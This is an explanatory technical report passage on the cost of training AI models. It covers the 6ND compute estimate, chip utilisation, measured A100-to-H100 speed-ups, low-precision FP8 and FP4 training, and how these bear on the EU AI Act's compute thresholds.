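# The cost of AI training compute from the A100 to the H100, and how many developers can afford frontier runs

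## How a number of operations becomes a bill

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers obtain it by buying or renting specialised chips, and the price of a given number of operations depends on which chips they use and how efficiently they use them. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, launched the A100 in 2020 and its successor, the H100, in 2022, and has since released several faster generations. Faster chips usually cost more, so finding out whether training has become cheaper takes some arithmetic. The answer matters for regulation as well as budgets, because some laws apply to any developer whose model took more than a fixed number of operations to train.

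### Counting the operations

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. Drawing images requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and training a neural network requires much the same. The network consists largely of parameters, which are adjustable numbers arranged in matrices. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the forward pass, the GPU multiplies the numbers that represent each token by one matrix of parameters after another to predict the next token. In the backward pass, it uses the error in that prediction to calculate how a small change to each parameter would have reduced the error. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to more text.

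Almost all of this computation is matrix multiplication. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that matrix multiplication suits GPUs well because the arithmetic grows with the cube of the matrices' size, while the data to move grows only with the square. The chip therefore spends less of its time waiting for data when the matrices are large.

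A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an A100 running for a week at its full 312 trillion FLOP/s would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Many chips multiply and add in one instruction. The research group Epoch AI counts that instruction as two FLOP in *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, because chip makers do the same when they state speeds.

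For a language model there is a simple estimate of the total. *CWM* (2025), the report on a code-writing model, gives the derivation. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size, one to find how the error depends on the parameters and one to find how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in turn. That adds 4 FLOP. With N parameters and D training tokens,

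training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) used this estimate to study how performance improves with scale, and the European Commission (2025) now offers it to developers in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The estimate omits some of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its context. For typical designs, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the omitted part at T/8D of the rest, where T is the length of the context in tokens and D, in this formula only, is the width of the model. At a width of about 8,000, the omitted part equals the rest only when the context reaches about 64,000 tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested the estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6%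 below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, an error too small to matter much here.

A mistake about N can greatly change the estimate. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters, the experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The computation for each token uses only some of the model's parameters, called the active parameters, so N has to be the active count. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The rule then yields 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Using the total count would yield 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too much and well above the threshold. Newer models can have an even smaller active share. *Supercharging Olmo-core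 for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) surveys public models and puts the active share at 28% for Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023, and under 4% for Kimi K3, from 2026.

The rule also covers only the tokens a model learns from in the ordinary way. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. 6ND does not count the forward passes needed to write those attempts. This omission used to matter little. DeepSeek used about 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour) on everything after pretraining and context extension. Two years later, the developer Reflection AI reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks. That is roughly 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice what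 the same model's pretraining took. Around four-fifths of those GPUs were generating text rather than updating parameters.

### From operations to dollars

Two lines of arithmetic connect training compute to its cost:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (dense peak × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The dense peak is the chip's highest specified speed, excluding the doubled figure that vendors quote for matrices in which half the entries are zero. A chip has a separate peak for each number format, which is the way it stores a number in bits. Formats with fewer bits are less precise but faster, and an 8-bit format typically has twice the peak of a 16-bit one. Utilisation is the share of the dense peak that a run achieves in useful model arithmetic.

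The price depends on how the developer gets the chips. A renter pays a cloud company by the hour, and the rate has to cover the chip, the building, the electricity and the company's margin. An owner pays for the hardware up front and calculates an hourly cost by dividing that sum by the hours of use.

The first line rearranges a formula in the European Commission's guidelines, in which training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. One example in the guidelines is a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

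That 50% is generous, since Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs. An older Epoch AI guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, explains why chips fall short of their peak. Memory often cannot deliver numbers as fast as the arithmetic units can use them. In a large cluster, data also has to cross a network between chips, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished.

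A utilisation figure means little unless the peak it refers to is also given. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) divides by the peak for the number format in use. Tao and colleagues divide by the 16-bit peak even for runs that do much of their arithmetic in 8 bits, so that all their runs are measured against the same peak. Both choices are reasonable, but the same run can score twice as high against the 16-bit peak as against the 8-bit peak.

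### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens, using chips with a dense peak of 10^15 FLOP/s at 50% utilisation, rented for $2 per GPU-hour. The rule gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each GPU-hour delivers 10^15 × 0.5 × 3,600 = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, so the run takes 2 million GPU-hours and costs $4 million. The table changes these inputs and keeps everything else the same.

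| Change | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 × 10^24 | 2 million | $4 million |
| Utilisation falls to 25% | 3.6 × 10^24 | 4 million | $8 million |
| Chip twice as fast, same rent | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1 million | $2 million |
| Chip twice as fast, twice the rent | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1 million | $4 million |
| Chip twice as fast, twice the rent, utilisation 25% | 3.6 × 10^24 | 2 million | $8 million |
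| Twice the parameters and twice the tokens | 1.44 × 10^25 | 8 million | $16 million |

A faster chip saves money only if its useful speed rises by more than its price. The fifth row shows that a developer who moves to a new chip before the software is ready for it can pay more for the same model. The number of chips does not change the bill as long as utilisation stays the same. A run that takes 500 hours on 4,000 chips would then take 250 hours on 8,000. But utilisation may fall in the larger cluster, because more chips have to exchange more data.

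### Two real runs

The 6ND rule gives nearly the same training compute for DeepSeek-V3 and Reflection AI's Beam, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP each. Beam's figure comes from its 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens.

DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but slower links between chips. Dividing the number of training operations by this GPU time gives about 343 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip. That is 35% of the dense 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak, and both percentages are valid because DeepSeek trained partly in 8 bits. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates that the whole run, including later stages, cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments.

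Beam ran on Nvidia's much newer GB300, which has a dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, more than twice that of the H800, but it still took more GPU-hours. Pretraining occupied 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 2.98 million GPU-hours after subtracting the 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts utilisation at 21% in steady running but 18% on average, because the job recovered from 103 interruptions and needed about half an hour after a typical restart to get back near full speed. The 18% excludes time lost to failures, reloading and repeated work. With that time included, useful arithmetic over the whole period was about 14% of the 16-bit peak. A budget based on the steady 21% would have allowed for just under 2 million GPU-hours, about a third too few.

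The two training runs show how much of a chip's advantage on paper can be lost in practice instead of lowering the bill, but they are not a controlled comparison of the chips. The models differ in design, DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic where Reflection AI mostly used 16-bit, and Beam was Reflection AI's first open-weight model. After a batch of fixes, the final fifth of Beam's pretraining lost far less time to interruptions.

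This especially affects mixtures of experts. Tao and colleagues, in a report on the Allen Institute for AI's training software, point out that useful arithmetic scales with the active parameters, while storage, synchronisation and updates scale with the total. A saving in FLOP may therefore not produce an equal saving in dollars. In an illustration with assumed numbers, a sparse model needs half the FLOP of a dense one to reach the same quality, but gets there only 1.08 times as fast on poorly adapted software and 1.67 times as fast on better software.

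### Why the bill matters to regulators

When a law applies above a fixed amount of training compute, the cost of reaching that threshold is the cost of performing that many operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as part of the test for whether a model is general-purpose. These thresholds don't change when operations get cheaper, so reaching them costs less.

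Heim and Koessler count the link between compute and cost as an advantage of compute thresholds, since it keeps the burden on developers with large resources. They also note that the link can weaken as cheaper hardware brings smaller developers into scope. Cheaper hardware does not make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP any more dangerous, they argue, so it is a reason to raise a threshold only because of the burden on developers and regulators, and raising the threshold means accepting more risk.

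Their own estimate for 10^25 FLOP was about $7 million, with H100s rented at $1.80 an hour, a rate they call optimistic. The estimate also seems optimistic about how efficiently the chips run. By the cost identity, each chip would have to sustain about 714 trillion useful FLOP/s, which is 72% of the H100's dense 16-bit peak and above the whole range that Erben and colleagues report. At 40% of peak, the same run would cost nearly $13 million. Training in 8 bits could close much of the gap, so the cost of crossing a threshold depends on the developer's engineering as well as on the market for chips.

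Epoch AI finds that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more and partly because hardware has improved. A fixed budget buys more operations as price-performance improves, but the biggest developers have raised their budgets faster than prices have fallen. A small developer can therefore get closer to a legal threshold while falling further behind the largest runs.

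## What changed in the chip from the A100 to the H100

The H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 3.2 times the A100's. Its useful speed, which is what matters for training cost, was only about 2.0 to 2.3 times as high in documented training runs, largely because memory and the links between chips improved less than the arithmetic units did.

### The two chips part by part

The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications for the A100 and H100, except for the network speeds, which come from *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024). Both columns describe the SXM version, which large clusters typically use in servers of eight. BF16 is a 16-bit format with the range of 32-bit numbers but less precision, and FP8 is a family of 8-bit formats.

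| | A100 (80 GB) | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 peak, trillion FLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 3.2 |
| Dense FP8 peak, trillion FLOP/s | no FP8 support | 1,979 | – |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.04 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.6 |
| Links within a server (NVLink) | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.5 |
| Network between servers, per server | 200 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 2.0 |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1.75 |

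The H100 page lists only the speeds for sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero. These are double the dense speeds, and the BF16 figure is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. The A100 page lists the dense BF16 speed first, at 312 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the H100 figure by the A100 figure gives a misleading ratio of 6.3, because it compares a sparse speed with a dense one.

The BF16 peak is the speed of the tensor cores, which are units built to multiply matrices. Other arithmetic runs much more slowly. Without tensor cores, the A100's BF16 speed is 39 trillion FLOP/s, an eighth of its peak, according to Nvidia's technical introduction to the H100 (2022).

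During training, a chip's memory holds the model's parameters, the extra numbers the training software keeps for updating them, and the intermediate results used in the backward pass. Large models don't fit on one chip. The parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B alone take up 810 GB at two bytes each, ten times what either an A100 or an H100 can hold. Because capacity did not grow, a model that had to be spread over many A100s needs about as many H100s. The H100s finish their share of the arithmetic sooner, so they also have to exchange results sooner.

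Chips exchange results over NVLink inside a server and over a slower network between servers. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can supply data to its tensor cores. Power affects the electricity bill and the number of chips a data centre can run. Fernandez and colleagues measured between 620 and 658 watts per H100 in training, close to the chip's maximum.

### Why arithmetic outran memory

Nvidia's introduction breaks the gain in peak speed into three factors. The H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain the tensor cores, which is 1.22 times the A100's 108. Each block does twice as many matrix operations per clock cycle, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast. Multiplied together, these factors make the H100's peak speed 3.2 times the A100's. A finer manufacturing process made room for the additional circuitry by fitting 80 billion transistors on the H100,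 compared with 54.2 billion on the A100, on a slightly smaller piece of silicon.

The main memory sits outside the processor die, so its bandwidth depends on how wide the connection is and how fast each wire carries data. Both chips have a memory interface 5,120 bits wide, so the H100's gain comes entirely from a newer type of memory with faster signalling. NVLink improved in a similar way. The A100 has 12 links with four pairs of wires in each direction, and the H100 has 18 links with two. This reduces the total from 48 pairs to 36 in each direction, but each pair is twice as fast, so the bandwidth is 1.5 times as high.

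When Nvidia launched the H100, it advertised nearly double the memory bandwidth of the A100. It was comparing the H100 with the first A100, which had 40 GB of memory and, according to the Nvidia datasheet, a bandwidth of 1,555 GB/s. The H100 has 1.6 times the bandwidth of the later 80 GB version.

Compute grew more than memory bandwidth from the A100 to the H100, so the H100 needs larger matrices to keep its tensor cores busy. At peak, the A100 performs 153 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory, and the H100 performs 295. Multiplying two n × n matrices in BF16 takes 2n³ FLOP and requires moving at least 6n² bytes, because the chip reads two matrices and writes one at two bytes per number. That is at most n/3 FLOP per byte, so the tensor cores can stay busy only if n exceeds about 460 on the A100 and about 890 on the H100.

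The matrices in a large language model are thousands of numbers wide, which is enough to meet both thresholds. Larger models still reach a higher share of the chip's peak speed. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports 44% of the A100's peak for its smallest model and 52% for its largest, which had a trillion parameters and ran on 3,072 chips.

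Besides multiplying matrices, a training run performs steps such as normalisation, which do only a few operations on each number they load, so memory bandwidth limits their speed. Suppose a run on A100s spends 75% of its time multiplying matrices and 25% on these memory-limited steps. If the H100 speeds up the first part 3.2-fold and the second 1.6-fold, the whole run becomes about 2.6 times as fast, not counting delays from communication between chips.

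### Where the rest of the peak goes

The training run for Llama 3.1 405B is the best-documented large run on H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on it, describes how the company divided the work among 16,384 chips. Meta split each matrix across the eight chips in one server, because this kind of split needs the most communication and NVLink, which links the chips within a server, is the fastest connection. Sixteen of these eight-chip groups formed a pipeline, each holding some of the model's layers and passing its results to the next, so one copy of the model filled 128 chips. Meta ran 128 copies on different text, and the copies combined their results before each update of the parameters.

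Every one of these splits costs time. In a pipeline, the last group has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first group runs out of work before the last has finished. Meta's report gives the idle time, as a share of working time, as

(P − 1) ÷ (V × M),

where P is the number of groups in the pipeline, V the number of separate stages each group holds, and M the number of small batches that pass through between updates. More small batches keep the pipeline fuller. But when Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, it kept the total batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy of the model received 16 sequences per update instead of 32. If each sequence passes through separately and V is 8, which is an assumption, idle time rises from 6% of working time to 12%. Measured utilisation fell from 43% of the BF16 peak to 41%, and Meta attributes the drop to the smaller batch per copy. In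 a later stage with sequences of 131,072 tokens it was 38%.

Utilisation also falls in other systems as chips are added. In *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), it fell from 32.5% to 27.9% for a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model as ByteDance added GPUs at a fixed batch size, again because of idle pipeline stages. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that going from 2,240 A100s to 3,360 shortened each training step of a 530-billion-parameter model from 60.1 to 44.4 seconds, so 50% more chips made training 35% faster.

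Communication between chips slows training only when transferring the data takes longer than the calculation done in the meantime. Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on increasing numbers of H100s, splitting the parameters across all the chips and gathering them again for each layer. Beyond 128 chips, the transfers took longer than the calculation. At 2,048 chips, each H100 did 37% less useful work than at 128 but drew only 6% less power. Having small groups of chips share each matrix, as Meta did, raised the speed at 2,048 chips by 53%, so much of the loss depends on how well engineers divide the work.

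A shared network can slow training further. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which interference from other traffic and network faults slowed training by 35% on average. A single slow chip can also delay thousands of others, because all of them must finish a step before the next begins. Meta saw training speed vary by 1–2% over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat.

Utilisation figures usually leave out time lost to failures. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. The other 419 included 148 caused by faulty GPUs, 72 by faults in GPU memory, 54 by software bugs and 35 by problems with network switches or cables. A failed chip usually stops the whole job, which must restart from its last saved state. Even so, Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

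An earlier run on A100s was interrupted more often. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports over 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 A100s. Per chip and day, that is about six times the rate of unplanned interruptions in the Llama run. The two runs were years apart and Meta had improved its tools by the second, so the difference is weak evidence about the chips themselves. The best systems now lose little training time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites ByteDance's ByteRobust system, which kept 9,600 GPUs training productively for 97% of three months.

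Meta budgeted 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. At 400 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, that takes about 26 million GPU-hours, or 67 days on 16,384 H100s. If only 90% of the time were productive, it would take about 29 million GPU-hours.

### The speed-up in practice

The closest A100 counterpart to Meta's run is in *MegaScale* (2024), a ByteDance report that gives 55.2% utilisation for a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 12,288 chips. The report calls them Ampere GPUs, and the A100 belongs to that generation. At the A100's peak, 55.2% utilisation is 172 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip. Meta's 400 trillion is 2.3 times that.

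The two companies trained different models with different software, so this ratio could be off in either direction. Two smaller studies are closer to controlled comparisons. Fernandez and colleagues ran the same workload in BF16 on both chips, using the best way of dividing the work for each. Utilisation fell from 59.7% on the A100 to 40.8% on the H100, which, given the H100's higher peak speed, implies a 2.2-fold speed-up. They attribute the drop to memory and link speeds growing more slowly than calculation speed, so that less of the communication could overlap with calculation.

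In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained small reference models on several European supercomputers. With the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and context length, an A100 processed 14,490 tokens a second and an H100 processed 29,170. Training on a trillion tokens would take 19,164 GPU-hours on A100s and 9,521 on H100s.

| Comparison | A100, useful trillion FLOP/s (share of dense BF16 peak) | H100, useful trillion FLOP/s (share of dense BF16 peak) | Speed-up |
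|---|---|---|---|
| *MegaScale* and Llama 3.1 405B | 172 (55%), 12,288 chips | 400 (41%), 16,384 chips | 2.3 |
| Fernandez and colleagues, same workload | 186 (60%) | 404 (41%) | 2.2 |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, same 1.7-billion-parameter model | 184 (59%), 252 chips | 370 (37%), 128 chips | 2.0 |

All three tests have limitations. Fernandez and colleagues timed only 50 training steps, and Nezhurina and colleagues used supercomputers whose A100s had 64 GB of memory and whose H100s had 96 GB. But the results agree well for such different settings, and the realised BF16 gain was roughly two-thirds of the gain in peak speed.

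The measured gain depends heavily on the A100 baseline, though. On the same 12,288 chips, the standard Megatron-LM software reached about 41% utilisation, 14 percentage points below ByteDance's. Meta's speed per H100 is 3.1 times the speed per A100 with Megatron-LM. A developer who changed chips and improved the software at the same time could have seen a threefold gain, but the better software alone would have made the old chips about a third faster.

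The H100 also looks less remarkable as a step in chip design when judged by the measured gain. Rahman (2024) of Epoch AI finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that peak 16-bit speed has grown by 36% a year. At that rate, it would have risen 1.85-fold in the two years between the A100 and the H100. Peak speed actually rose 3.2-fold, far more than the trend, but useful speed rose only slightly more than the trend. Per watt of maximum power, peak speed rose by about 80% and useful speed by 15% to 33%.

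Nvidia's claims were much larger. The "6x" in its 2022 introduction compares the H100's FP8 peak with the A100's 16-bit peak, so a factor of two comes from the change of number format. In the same document, Nvidia claimed training would be "up to 9x" faster, but its performance figures were preliminary estimates. They assumed a faster network for the H100 clusters than for the A100 clusters and, in some cases, a switching system not yet on sale. Nvidia's product page lists a smaller projected speedup of up to four times for a model the size of GPT-3.

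Nvidia's figure assumes FP8, so the BF16 measurements don't rule out a fourfold gain. To reach it, FP8 would have to make the entire run 1.7 to 2 times as fast as it is in BF16, and FP8's peak throughput is only twice that of BF16. A ninefold gain would require a run about four times as fast as in BF16, which is more than the change of format could provide even in theory.

### The chips that followed

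The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it helps mainly where memory was the limit. The next generation, Blackwell, raised the BF16 peak again. *Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on 8-bit training, gives dense peaks for the B200 and preliminary ones for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the BF16 peak of the B300 Max-Q, the GPU in the GB300 systems that trained Reflection AI's Beam.

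Peak speed can differ between chips of the same generation. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for each GPU in a GB200 rack by halving Nvidia's sparse-matrix figure for the rack and dividing by its 72 GPUs. That is about a tenth more than the B200's peak.

The peak speeds of newer chips are at least as hard to reach. Beam's steady utilisation of 21% is about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s per B300, not much more than Meta got from an H100 with Llama 3.1 405B. However, Beam is a mixture of experts, which is harder to run efficiently than Llama. Nvidia's recent gains have also been larger in number formats with fewer bits. From the H100 to Rubin, the BF16 peak rises fourfold and the FP8 peak almost ninefold.

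The table gives peak dense throughput in trillion FLOP/s. The FP4 column is for NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the ratios between formats, not taken from a separate specification.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | – | – |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| B200 | 2,200 | 4,500 | about 9,000 |
| B300 Max-Q | 2,250 | about 4,500 | about 13,500 |
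| Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 | up to 17,500 | up to 35,000 |

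## What BF16, FP8 and FP4 do to the cost of an operation

An H100 can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and it rents for the same price either way. But using 8-bit numbers cuts the cost of a training run by much less than half, because only part of the work can run in 8 bits and converting the numbers takes time. Measured reductions in step time range from 7% to 22%. Lower precision can also make a model learn slightly less from each token, which cancels some of the saving.

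### How the formats store a number

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, some exponent bits and some fraction bits. Its value is normally

± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent.

More exponent bits give a format a wider range, and more fraction (or "mantissa") bits give it finer steps. BF16 keeps all eight exponent bits of the standard 32-bit format (FP32) and drops most of the fraction bits. FP8 comes in two versions named after their bit counts. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, while E5M2 has five and two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses the 4-bit format E2M1.

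| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Steps between 1 and 2 | Nearest value to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^−45 | 8.4 million | 0.7000000 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 9.2 × 10^−41 | 128 | 0.699 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 4 | 0.75 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 8 | 0.6875 |
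| FP4, E2M1 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

A chip multiplies two floating-point numbers by adding their exponents and multiplying their fractions. Multiplying shorter fractions takes far fewer transistors, so designers can fit more multipliers into the same area. Numbers with fewer bits also use less memory and bandwidth.

### How scaling keeps values in range

The numbers in a training run span a much wider range than FP8 can hold. Gradients, which measure how the error depends on each parameter or intermediate result, are often tiny, and E4M3 rounds anything below about 0.001 to zero. Training software therefore divides a group of numbers by a shared scaling factor before rounding them, and multiplies the factor back in afterwards. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models*, give the usual rule:

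S = max|x| ÷ Vmax

Q(x) = round(x ÷ S)

Vmax is the largest value the format can hold. Suppose the largest gradient in a group is 2 × 10^−5. In E4M3, S is then 2 × 10^−5 ÷ 448, or about 4.5 × 10^−8. Dividing by S turns the largest gradient into 448 and a gradient of 10^−6 into 22.4, which rounds to 22. Multiplying 22 by S gives 9.8 × 10^−7, an error of about 2%. Without the scaling factor, both gradients would have rounded to zero.

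One unusually large number can make scaling less effective, because it sets the scale for its whole group. In E4M3, any value more than about 460,000 times smaller than the group's largest rounds to zero even after scaling. With smaller groups, an outlier affects fewer values, but there are more scaling factors to compute and store. The FP8 baseline in Nvidia's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) follows DeepSeek's method, with one factor for each block of 128 × 128 parameters and one for each run of 128 activations (the intermediate results that layers pass on) or gradients.

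The size of the groups also affects the choice of FP8 version. When a whole matrix shares one scaling factor, developers typically use E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. Tang and colleagues explain that E4M3 has enough range for both passes when each small block has its own factor.

### One training step in mixed precision

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of parameters. The 6ND rule counts three matrix products for each of these layers, one forward and two backward. In a typical FP8 recipe, a step goes like this:

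1. The software rounds a working copy of the parameters and the incoming activations to FP8. The tensor cores multiply them, add up the products in higher precision and write the result in BF16.
2. Between linear layers, the chip computes normalisation and the attention core in BF16 or FP32. The attention core compares each token with the others to get scores, turns the scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and uses the weights to combine information from the other tokens.
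3. In the backward pass, the software rounds the gradient arriving at each linear layer to FP8. The tensor cores multiply it by the parameters to get the gradient for the layer before, and by the saved activations to get the gradient for the parameters.
4. The software accumulates the parameter gradients in FP32. The optimiser, the part of the software that updates the parameters, applies them to a master copy that is also in FP32.

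The master copy needs the extra precision because each update is so small. If a parameter equals 1 and an update adds 0.001, the sum rounds back to 1 in BF16, because the next BF16 value above 1 is about 1.008. A thousand such updates should double the parameter, but in BF16 they would leave it unchanged.

DeepSeek-V3 followed this pattern. According to Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek ran all three matrix products of the quantised linear layers in FP8. It kept the original precision for the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers), the output layer, the router that picks experts, normalisation and attention.

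The FP32 copies limit the memory saving. Training with the common Adam optimiser takes 16 bytes per parameter to store the master copy, the gradient and two running averages. Shrinking the working copy from two bytes to one saves little by comparison, though 8-bit activations also help. Wang and colleagues measured a fall in peak memory of 5% to 14%.

### Why twice the peak does not halve the bill

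If a share p of the step time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole step speeds up by

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

FP8 doubles the H100's peak speed relative to BF16. But Tang and colleagues report that Nvidia's guide to Transformer Engine, its library for low-precision training, puts the actual speed-up of matrix products at about 1.7 times on this generation of chips. Memory bandwidth is part of the reason. An FP8 product with a BF16 result has twice the peak speed of a BF16 product but still moves two-thirds as many bytes, so the matrices have to be about 1,180 numbers wide to keep the H100's tensor cores busy, compared with 890 in BF16.

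With s = 1.7 and p = 0.5, the step runs 1.26 times as fast and costs 21% less. The table shows the speed-up for other shares. The last column uses the peak ratio between FP4 and BF16 on the GB300.

| Share of step time accelerated (p) | FP8 as measured, s = 1.7 | FP8 at peak, s = 2 | FP4 at peak, s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.71 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 1.54 | 2.40 |
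| 90% | 1.59 | 1.82 | 4.00 |

If a faster format speeds up only a fraction p of the running time, the whole run can speed up by at most a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 2 when p is one half. Much of the remaining work gains nothing from shorter numbers. For instance, the softmax function needs exponentials, which the H100 computes at about 3.9 trillion a second in almost any format. Time spent waiting for other chips also counts toward 1 − p, so a large cluster may gain less than a single server.

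Wang and colleagues timed training steps for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 in both formats:

| Model and context length | Forward pass, BF16 → FP8 | Backward pass, BF16 → FP8 | Whole step, BF16 → FP8 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 32,000 tokens | 841 → 875 ms | 2,329 → 2,075 ms | 3,170 → 2,950 ms | 7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 463 → 529 ms | 1,567 → 1,061 ms | 2,030 → 1,590 ms | 22% |
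| 7 billion parameters, 32,000 tokens | 2,790 → 2,660 ms | 6,800 → 5,700 ms | 9,590 → 8,360 ms | 13% |
| 7 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 1,760 → 2,300 ms | 5,320 → 3,230 ms | 7,080 → 5,530 ms | 22% |

In three of the four cases the forward pass got slower, probably because converting the numbers took longer than the faster multiplication saved. In those cases the whole saving came from the backward pass. The gain was smaller with longer contexts, which is expected when attention stays in BF16 and takes up more of the step, but the model was also split across more chips at the longer length. With s = 1.7, the formula gives values of p between about 17% and 53% for these times.

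The same study lists throughput gains of 4% to 19%, which don't quite match its step times. A step that does the same work in 22% less time should have 28% higher throughput. If the throughput figures are correct, steps take only 4% to 16% less time.

DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in FP8, but its chips did less useful work per second than Meta's H100s did in BF16, so its run doesn't show a larger gain from FP8. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the format, because DeepSeek also had slower links between chips and trained a mixture-of-experts model.

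### Whether FP8 models learn as well

A faster step saves money only if the model still learns about as much from it. Developers check this by comparing the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with that of a BF16 run on the same data.

Wang and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens in both FP8 and BF16, and the loss curves were almost indistinguishable. After fine-tuning, the FP8 version scored 17.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, against 17.5% for BF16. It did worse on graduate-level science questions (29.5% against 31.9%) and slightly better on coding. But they started from a model that Qwen's developers had already trained, and 160 billion tokens is about 1% of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

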